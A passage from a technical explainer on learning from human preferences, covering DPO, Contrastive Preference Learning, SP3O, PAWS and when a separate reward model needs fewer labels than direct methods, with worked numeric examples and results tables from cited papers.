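The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when people compare two of them. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

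Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other one. The policy acts as its own reward model, and a response's implied reward depends on how much training has changed its probability. Suppose the starting policy gives two responses 20% of the time each, and training changes this to 40% and 10%. With $\beta = 1$, the implied rewards differ by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, so the predicted chance that people choose the first response is 80%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio between the two probabilities would have to change by a factor of $4^{10}$, or about a million, to give the same prediction.

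DPO needs no reinforcement learning and generates no responses during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as effective as standard RLHF in sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue. But DPO is also subject to score inflation, which can push the losing responses' probabilities towards zero, whatever the value of $\beta$.

### The same idea for sequences of actions

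DPO treats a response as one action and compares responses to the same prompt. A robot's clips contain many actions and may start in different states, and what happens next can depend on chance. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, handle this by assuming that people judge regret. They also add a bonus for varied actions, with weight $\alpha$, to the objective. The optimal advantage, or negative regret, then has a simple link to the best policy:

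$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

The method, Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), therefore replaces the advantages in the choice formula with the policy's own log-probabilities:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\sum_{t \in A} \gamma^t \alpha \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \sum_{t \in B} \gamma^t \alpha \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right)$$

Suppose the policy gives the two actions in clip A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the two in clip B probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5. The products are 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B, so with $\alpha = \gamma = 1$, the formula predicts that A will be preferred two-thirds of the time.

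Comparisons leave a constant undetermined, and the wrong value could keep the delivery van driving back and forth. CPL also fixes this constant, because raising every advantage by the same amount would make the action probabilities add up to more than 1. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the best policy with unlimited comparisons. They also prove that its policy is always optimal for some reward, but with few comparisons, that may not be the reward people have in mind.

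*Contrastive Preference Learning: Learning from Human Feedback without RL* compares CPL with P-IQL offline on six simulated robot-arm tasks. P-IQL is a two-stage method that learns a reward from the comparisons and then trains a policy with IQL. The table gives average success rates.

| Comparisons | Imitating preferred clips | P-IQL | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3.1 million (every pair of 2,500 clips) | 51% | 56% | 67% |
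| 10,000 (20,000 clips, each used once) | 51% | 63% | 68% |

When the policies learned from camera images, CPL's lead shrank to 3 points with the larger set of comparisons and nearly vanished with the smaller one. CPL still trained 1.6 times as fast. Neither set was small, though, and a program supplied all the labels.

### Where the probability goes

With a few hundred labels and thousands of possible states and actions, many policies have the same CPL loss, including some that favour actions absent from the recorded clips. To distinguish between these policies, Hejna and colleagues multiply the losing clip's total log-probability by a number below 1, such as 0.5, before subtracting it from the winning clip's total. If both totals are −2, the difference is −1. If both rise to −1, the difference rises to −0.5 and the loss falls, so the loss favours policies that stay close to recorded behaviour.

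DPO can also favor responses that the comparisons don't cover. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses and one label, which marks the first as better than the second. The starting policy gives each of the first two half the time and never gives the third. A policy that gives the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% has the lowest possible DPO loss, because it never gives the second. Standard RLHF can't produce this policy, because its best policy gives only responses that the starting policy sometimes gives.

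That difference depends on a probability being exactly zero, but a language model gives every response some probability. A reward model that overrates the third response would also fit the label just as well. The more important difference in practice is that reinforcement learning generates responses like the third during training and penalises them if the starting policy rarely gave them, while DPO uses only the responses in its dataset. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one uncompared response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated uncompared responses, but the KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

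DPO can even make the preferred response less likely. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it falls if both become rarer but the loser does so faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. To see how it happens, imagine a model that places three answers on a single scale, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. An answer's logit is its position times an adjustable number $h$, which starts at 0. A label that prefers "No" to "Never" pushes $h$ up, because "No" is higher on the scale:

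| | Yes | No | Never | DPO loss ($\beta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h = 0$ | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.69 |
| $h = 1$ | 84% | 11% | 4% | 0.31 |

The loss has more than halved, and the model now usually gives the opposite answer. This shift also happens in real models. When Razin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most. In a larger experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests to others, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

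The effect is strongest when the model represents the two responses similarly. Removing such pairs from the data prevented the drop in refusals and worked better than adding a term to the loss that rewards imitating the preferred response. But removing pairs doesn't help DPO find good responses that are missing from the data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that nothing in the loss is designed to make those responses more likely.

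### SP3O: comparing clips from the current policy

SP3O avoids some of these problems by collecting new comparisons throughout training. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy produces several trajectories, and the method cuts them into clips and pairs the clips at random.
2. Labellers compare each pair several times. If a share $\hat p$ of the answers favour clip A, the estimated gap in value is $D = \ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$. For example, 40 wins out of 50 give a gap of 1.39.
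3. The method changes the policy to increase the average of

$$D \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}$$

4. After several updates, the new policy becomes the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the next round begins.

Here $\pi(A)$ is the product of a policy's probabilities for the actions in clip A, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy before the latest update. The update makes the actions in A more likely if $D$ is positive and less likely if $D$ is negative. Limits on the ratios keep each change small.

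*SP3O* assumes that people add up the rewards in a clip and then add what they expect the current policy to earn afterwards. A person judging the delivery van would therefore consider how it is likely to drive after the clip, not the best route it could take. People's forecasts may be wrong by up to $\nu$. With clips of $L$ steps and $N$ steps shown in total, the error in the estimated value of a policy is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

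$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L \ln(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

Longer clips reduce the effect of bad forecasts but leave fewer clips to learn from. With $\gamma = 0.99$, lengthening clips from 5 to 50 steps reduces the weight on $\nu$ from 0.96 to 0.61 and makes the first term 3.2 times as large. In a running task, the best clip length rose with the number of steps shown, which is consistent with the formula.

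When episodes were longest, SP3O with a suitable clip length beat three other methods without reward models, including an online version of DPO, on three simulated robots. It also beat online DPO at making a 6-billion-parameter language model less toxic, and about matched P3O, the method it extends. The simulated labeller in the robot tests had exact information about what happened after each clip, which people wouldn't have.

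This approach needs a very large number of labels. The robot experiments used 50 answers per pair. With 1,000-step trajectories and 50-step clips, each round has 900 pairs, so 100 rounds need 4.5 million answers. A reward model trained on old answers can score new behaviour, but SP3O needs new answers whenever the reference policy changes. *SP3O* acknowledges this and suggests using AI feedback or a learned preference model, which would bring back many of the problems of a reward model.

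### PAWS: scoring whole clips only

PAWS keeps a learned score but never uses it to judge a single step. It first trains an advantage function on the comparisons, using the standard loss on each clip's sum $A(\tau)$. It then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to better clips:

$$L = -\sum_{\tau} e^{A(\tau)/\lambda} \sum_{t \in \tau} \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The three reward models in the box-closing example would all give the clip the same weight, so it no longer matters which one training produces. But the policy imitates a mistake in a good clip as strongly as everything else in it.

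$\lambda$ controls how selective the method is. *PAWS* chooses it to give a target effective number of clips, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, where $w$ is a clip's weight. For four clips with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the effective number is 2.1 when $\lambda = 1$ and 1.3 when $\lambda = 0.5$. With 500 comparisons, training worked best when the effective number was 10% of the data. With 50 comparisons, a considerably larger share was better, because a policy can't learn much from a few clips.

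*PAWS* provides the most direct comparison of these approaches with few labels. The table gives average success rates on ten simulated robot-arm tasks over ten runs. IPL is another method without a separate reward model.

| Method | Learned score | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating all clips | None | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| CPL | None | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| IPL | None | 45.7% | 59.8% |
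| P-IQL | Used on single steps | 48.9% | 70.7% |
| Preference Transformer | Used on single steps | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| PAWS (two versions) | Used on whole clips | 50.8–51.6% | 78.2–78.3% |

With 50 comparisons, both methods without a separate score did slightly worse than imitation, which ignores the labels. PAWS did best, by a narrow margin. Some of the improvement from 50 to 500 comparisons comes from having more clips, since imitation also improved, by 11 points.

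The same pattern appeared when ten people each gave 50 answers per task. When opening a door, CPL succeeded 56% of the time, imitation 74%, the Preference Transformer 77%, and the two versions of PAWS 82% and 86%. When pressing a button, CPL did slightly better than imitation but worse than the methods with a learned score.

Another test kept the advantage function and changed only how the policy used it. Weighting single steps instead of whole clips lowered success from about 51% to 40–44% with 50 comparisons, and from 78% to 63–67% with 500. This is good evidence that unreliable step scores hurt performance. But the clips came from four policies of different skill, so most were probably good or bad throughout. The paper predicts that weighting single steps would work better when good and bad actions alternate within a clip.

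### Why a reward model can need fewer labels

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF, which trains a separate reward model, and DPO, which doesn't, produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum. This holds for any number of comparisons, however badly they cover the possible responses.

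Yet two-stage training usually works better in language-model experiments. Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations, and their results best supported the idea that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. When it is, a simple reward model is easier to learn from the labels, and reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rewards.

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, construct a case where this makes a large difference. A response has two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. The reward model just has to find those $k$ features. The policy also has to anticipate the second token, because a first token is worth choosing if it is likely to lead to a good second one. What the policy must learn about the first token therefore depends on the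 starting policy's habits and can involve all $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, and leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the errors are

$$\text{reward model: at most } \sqrt{\frac{k \ln d}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: at least } \frac{d}{n}$$

With $k = 5$, $d = 10{,}000$ and 10,000 comparisons, the formulas give 0.07 with a reward model and 1 without one. With 10 million comparisons, they give 0.002 and 0.001, so these bounds no longer show an advantage for the reward model, although a slower method of fitting the reward would keep that advantage. The guaranteed benefit is clearest when labels are scarce. It also depends on a penalty that pushes the reward model to use few features, and the proof assumes that the correct parameters for the second token are known before training.

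To test the idea, Shi and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter model on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, once as a reward model and once with DPO. They did this separately for labels about safety and about overall quality. In both cases, the reward model did better than DPO's implied reward as the number of comparisons shrank. They evaluated only the rewards, not policies trained on them.

### When each approach wins

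With unlimited comparisons and perfect training, Shi and colleagues show that the result depends on what the two models can express:

| Reward model can express the true reward | Policy model can express the best policy | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or equal |
| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
| No | No | Equal if both can express the same rewards; otherwise either |

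They argue that the second row is more realistic than the third, because a policy has more to represent than a reward model. Collecting new comparisons for DPO doesn't always close the gap in the second row. In the last row, new comparisons can make DPO better than RLHF when both models can express the same rewards.

The two approaches can also be combined. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, compared a separate preference model with DPO's implied one, using the same labels and starting model. The separate model judged newly generated responses more accurately. Their method, DP3O, trains a separate model, then uses its predicted probabilities, mixed with the original labels, as targets for DPO. If the separate model predicts that people would choose a response 60% of the time, that prediction alone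 gives a finite target gap of $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$, as with label smoothing. DP3O performed about as well as repeatedly generating and labelling new responses, and took about 42% less training time.

No reward, separate or implied, can represent preferences that go in a circle. Suppose a person prefers whichever gait is better on at least two of speed, stability and smoothness:

| | Speed | Stability | Smoothness |
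|---|---|---|---|
| Gait A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Gait B | Worst | Best | Middle |
| Gait C | Middle | Worst | Best |

When gait A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, no three scores fit the answers. DPO has the same limitation as a reward model because it also relies on the Bradley–Terry formula. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a method for finding a policy that no other policy beats on average. If the three gaits were the only options and every win counted equally, that policy would use each a third of the time. The method takes the preferences between all pairs as given and doesn't address how to learn them from a few comparisons.
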